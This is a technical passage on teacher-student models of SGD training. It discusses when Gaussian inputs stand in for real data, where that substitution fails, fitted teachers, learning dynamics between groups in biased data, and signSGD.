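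The planted teachers in this experiment had twice as many hidden units as the students, so no student could match its teacher exactly. The Gaussian data still had no easy examples, so a target that the student cannot represent is not enough to create them. Easy and hard examples also appeared when the teacher acted directly on the structured inputs. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of the inputs, but not its assumption that labels depend on latent coordinates.

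### When Gaussian inputs are a good substitute

The hidden manifold has only one layer between the latent coordinates and the pixels. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) replaced this layer with trained image generators, deep networks that turn random latent vectors into pictures resembling their training images. The teacher still labels the latent vector. The generator affects the equations only through the covariances among pixels and between pixels and latent coordinates, which the team estimated by generating many images.

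They then compared the predictions with single SGD runs, again with two hidden units in each network. According to the paper, the predictions match the runs exactly for convolutional generators and for normalising flows (a type of invertible generator), both trained on CIFAR10. This is stronger evidence than the final errors on MNIST because it covers the whole error curve and the inputs look like photographs. But the labels still came from a teacher with random weights.

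Goldt and colleagues proved the equivalence for generators with one layer, provided that the function $f$ does not change too abruptly and the student's weights are bounded. The student's weight vectors must also avoid a few special directions in which the dependence between pixels adds up. Small groups of the $u_i$, the pixel values before $f$ acts on them, may be strongly correlated, but the fourth powers of the correlations, summed over all pairs, must be small compared with $\sqrt d$. The conditions are stricter if $f$ has a quadratic Hermite component, as ReLU does. For deep generators the equivalence is a conjecture, both for one-pass SGD and for students trained to the minimum of a loss on a fixed data set.

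*Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) proves a version of the conjecture for one-pass SGD and a different class of inputs. The entries of each input must be independent, with the same mean and variance as in the Gaussian case, but can otherwise have almost any distribution with enough finite moments. The overlaps then follow the same deterministic equations as for Gaussian inputs, over any number of steps proportional to $d$. The result also covers mixtures of such distributions with different centres.

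The loss has to be smooth, and neither the teacher nor the student's starting point may rely too heavily on a few inputs. If a typical weight is about 1, no weight may exceed $d^{\zeta}$ for some fixed $\zeta$ below $1/8$. With a million inputs this limit is at most 5.6. The limit is needed because the proof again uses the central limit theorem, which fails if a few terms dominate the sum. Much of the proof shows that SGD does not create such dominant weights during training.

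This theorem explains why the exact distribution of each input hardly matters in many planted models. It does not cover images, whose pixels are strongly dependent, and Gheissari and Jagannath say that their argument relies on independence.

### Where the substitution fails

Phase retrieval gives a simple counterexample when the student starts with its entire weight on the first input. The part of the drift that shrinks its weight vector is then proportional to $m_4 - 1$, where $m_4$ is the fourth moment of this input, scaled to variance 1. This difference is 2 for a Gaussian input and 0 for an input that equals $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, although both have the same mean and variance. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the training curves for these two input distributions differ for all but at most one learning rate. Sparse teachers also violate the theorem's condition on the weights,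 so it does not apply to those used with diagonal networks.

The substitution can also fail during the search for a hidden direction, even from an ordinary random start. Gheissari and Jagannath use skewed inputs and the teacher function $\mathrm{He}_3 + \mathrm{He}_2$, which has information exponent 2. With Gaussian inputs, the drift vanishes when the overlap between student and teacher is zero, but skewed inputs leave a drift of order $1/\sqrt d$. This drift disappears from the deterministic equations, but at a random start, where the overlap is tiny, it is as large as the other terms.

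The search therefore depends on more than the mean and covariance of the inputs. A steady push of this kind can affect when the student escapes and the final sign of its overlap.

Real labels cause a more serious problem. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) studies linear students at the minimum of a convex training loss, so its results concern the end of training rather than the path of SGD. Let $\mu$ be the fitted weight vector, averaged over many possible training sets. According to the paper's formula, which rests on an unproved comparison principle, the student's output on a fresh input $x$ behaves like $x\cdot\mu$ plus independent Gaussian noise, so the output is Gaussian only if $x\cdot\mu$ is.

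A random teacher makes this likely, but real labels pull $\mu$ towards the features that distinguish the classes, and images can be far from Gaussian along those directions. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7, and its outputs were clearly not Gaussian. When they replaced the images with Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance, the classifier's performance changed substantially, while their formula tracked its performance on the real images. The agreement on relabelled MNIST therefore does not carry over to the task the images were collected for.

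Whether Gaussian inputs predict the right generalisation error also depends on the loss. In a second experiment, Yaakoubi and colleagues used a planted linear teacher, 50 examples and 30 independent inputs whose distribution had two peaks. With squared loss, Gaussian inputs gave the right error even though the student's real outputs were not Gaussian. When the loss also included the absolute error, the Gaussian prediction was wrong. Squared error is a special case because it depends on the outputs only through their second moments.

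### Fitting a teacher to real labels

With squared loss and a linear student, it is possible to define a teacher for any data set. Let $\theta^*$ be the best linear predictor of the real labels, and call what it misses $z = y - x\cdot\theta^*$. By construction $z$ is uncorrelated with every input. If $H$ is the matrix of average products of inputs, the drift of one-pass SGD is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = -\eta\, H\,(\theta - \theta^*),$$

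exactly as if the labels had come from a planted teacher. This requires no Gaussian inputs. Loureiro and co-authors used fitted teachers in 2021 to predict learning curves on real data, that is, the error as a function of the number of examples.

The approximation is in the noise term, whose covariance depends on the fourth moments of the inputs and on whether the size of $z$ varies with the input. A planted model with Gaussian inputs and independent label noise leaves out both effects. At a small learning rate, the noise term contributes little and the error curve depends almost entirely on $H$ and $\theta^*$, so a close match is no evidence that the Gaussian assumptions are right. Testing them requires a learning rate at which the noise visibly raises the error, or repeated training on a small data set.

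A fitted teacher also changes the meaning of label noise. Suppose the true label is $u^2 - 1$, where $u$ is one of many independent standard Gaussian inputs. The best linear predictor is zero, so for a linear student the whole label acts as noise with variance 2, though a student with quadratic units could learn it perfectly. The residual $z$ therefore measures how well a particular kind of student can do, and it can be large even when the labels are recorded correctly.

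Finally, estimating $\theta^*$ well takes much more data than the student uses during most of its training, so a fitted teacher is more useful for explaining an observed learning curve than for forecasting one from a small sample.

### Two groups with different teachers

In real data sets, different features often predict the label for different groups. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., NeurIPS 2024) gives each group its own teacher. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds with opposite centres, and each label is the sign of the input's projection onto its group's teacher. A linear student trains on both groups by one-pass SGD with squared loss.

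No student of this kind can reach zero error. Even for a single group centred at zero, the best linear predictor of a sign has a mean squared error of 0.36, and having two different teachers makes the task harder. The model can still be solved exactly, and simulations with 1,000 inputs closely followed the solution.

The drift is fastest along the line between the two centres, where the inputs vary most. In units of $d$ steps, the student learns this direction in a time of about $1/(\eta(v+\Delta))$ and the teachers in about $1/(\eta\Delta)$, where $v$ is the mean squared entry of the vector that shifts the centres and $\Delta$ is the average variance within the groups. In one example, $v = 16$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, so the two times are 0.12 and 20. The teachers are identical here, and the position along the line between the centres is a spurious feature that gives the right label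 for 90 per cent of the examples. The student first relies on this feature and later replaces it with the true rule.

When the two groups have different teachers, which group has the lower error can change twice during training. In the table's example, the large group makes up 75 per cent of the data and has an input variance of 0.1, while the small group has an input variance of 0.5.

| Stage of training | What gives a group the advantage | Group ahead |
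|---|---|---|
| Early | one label is much more common than the other in the group, and the group is large | large |
| Middle | high input variance | small |
| Late | high share of the data times standard deviation | large (0.24 against 0.18) |

The late rule holds for small learning rates. A measurement taken midway through training would therefore give the wrong idea of which group the finished model performs better on.

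Jain and colleagues tested these predictions with two-layer ReLU networks on images. For MNIST, they put the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other, rotated some of the images, and trained the network to detect the rotation. This let them set each group's share of the data, its brightness (which corresponds to input variance) and its proportion of rotated images. In one setting, a group with 10 per cent of the data was five times as bright as the other. The rule in the table gives 0.10 for this group and 0.18 for the larger, darker one. As predicted, the bright group was ahead at first and the larger group at the end. When rotations were more common in one group than in the other, the early stage also appeared, and the lead changed a second time.

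The researchers divided eight CIFAR10 classes into two groups and used labels based on the real classes. The brighter group again had the advantage, and the darker one needed a larger share of the data to catch up. Changing the shares made almost no difference until late in training, also as predicted. In all these experiments, the theory predicted the order and direction of the effects but not the error curves, and the researchers could not control the distance between the groups' centres. The paper reports similar changes in which group was ahead on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and with other architectures and losses.

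### Attention, text and depth

Language models use attention layers, which combine the tokens in a sequence with weights that depend on their content. A very small attention layer still allows the reduction to overlaps. Suppose it has a query vector $q$ for the token being updated, a key vector $k$ for the tokens it is compared with, and a value vector $v$ that determines what information is taken from them. The output depends on each token only through its projections onto these three vectors. If the tokens are independent Gaussian vectors and a teacher of the same form supplies the labels, one-pass SGD on sequences of fixed length can be described with only 15 changing overlaps, nine between student and teacher vectors and six among the student vectors.

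This version leaves out most of what attention does in text, where a model uses the dependencies between tokens to predict the next one. Practical attention layers also use large matrices instead of single vectors, which brings back the difficulties of wide networks. The scaling-law prediction of Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, starts from real text but includes no teacher and no equation for the steps of SGD.

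The depth of these models is also only partly realistic. The trained image generators have many layers between the latent coordinates and the pixels, but the student still has only two. In 2020, Goldt, Mézard and co-authors described finding solvable models of nonlinear students with more layers as an open problem, even for uncorrelated inputs. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues analysed a multi-layer teacher in 2026, but not with SGD.

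### Adaptive optimisers

Most large models are trained with Adam or a related method, which rescales the step for each weight. Without its running averages, Adam reduces to signSGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Training on labels from a planted linear teacher shows how this update changes learning compared with SGD.

Take Gaussian inputs, Gaussian label noise, a batch size of one and a step of $c/\sqrt d$ for each weight. If $E$ is the generalisation error and $t$ counts time in units of $d$ steps, the argument used for ordinary SGD gives

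$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{4c}{\pi}\,\frac{E}{\sqrt{E+\sigma^2}} + c^2.$$

The first term comes from the drift. The average product of two signs is $2/\pi$ times the arcsine of the correlation. The correlation between one input and the student's error on the example is small, so its arcsine is close to the correlation itself. The second term is the squared length of the step, which no longer depends on the error.

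Unlike ordinary SGD, signSGD does not take smaller steps as the student approaches the teacher. Even with exact labels, its error stops falling at $E = \pi^2c^2/16$, or about 0.006 for $c = 0.1$, so it needs a decaying learning rate even when the student can match the teacher perfectly. With label noise of $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and the same $c$, the error stops falling at about 0.042.

SignSGD has an advantage when the inputs have unequal variances. The drift of a weight is proportional to the variance of its input under SGD, but to the standard deviation under signSGD. A weight whose input has a hundredth of the variance therefore learns 10 times more slowly under signSGD, instead of 100 times more slowly under SGD. The advantage requires the high-variance and low-variance directions to line up with individual inputs, because signSGD treats each coordinate separately. Rotating the inputs could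 remove the advantage, though it would leave SGD unchanged.

The calculation shows that the planted framework can be applied to a different update rule, but that even a basic result, that sampling noise vanishes at the teacher, may no longer hold. The equation does not include the memory that Adam's running averages add to the updates.

### What a matching error curve can show

Researchers who use planted models value them because every term in the equations has a known cause, so the proposed mechanism can be tested. Goldt and colleagues regard their comparisons with image data as strong evidence that the hidden manifold model captures one-pass learning in two-layer networks. Critics reply that two systems can have the same error curve for different reasons, so a match on real data does not identify the mechanism.

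The theory itself supports this objection. In the hidden manifold model, two functions $f$ with the same mean, mean square and value of $b$ give identical learning curves, so one cannot tell from the curve which of them produced the inputs. More generally, the wider the range of inputs that Gaussian theory describes correctly, the less one can learn about the inputs from a successful prediction. This breadth is useful for predicting the error, but it makes it harder to infer how the data or the network are structured.

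Small and very wide planted networks, for example, both reach a plateau before their hidden units specialise, but the units are nearly identical at that point only in the small networks. When a network trained on MNIST stays for a while at the error of a one-unit network, either explanation could apply. Comparing its hidden units' weight vectors during the plateau would help to decide between them without requiring a teacher.

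Experiments that change one cause at a time are more informative than a matching curve, because any other explanation would have to account for each change too. Jain and colleagues changed a group's brightness, its share of the data or the balance of its labels, and the theory predicted which group would gain and at what stage of training. The tests are qualitative and use small networks on image data. They support the claim that certain properties of the data matter at certain times, but they don't show that the linear student's equations describe what happens inside the network.
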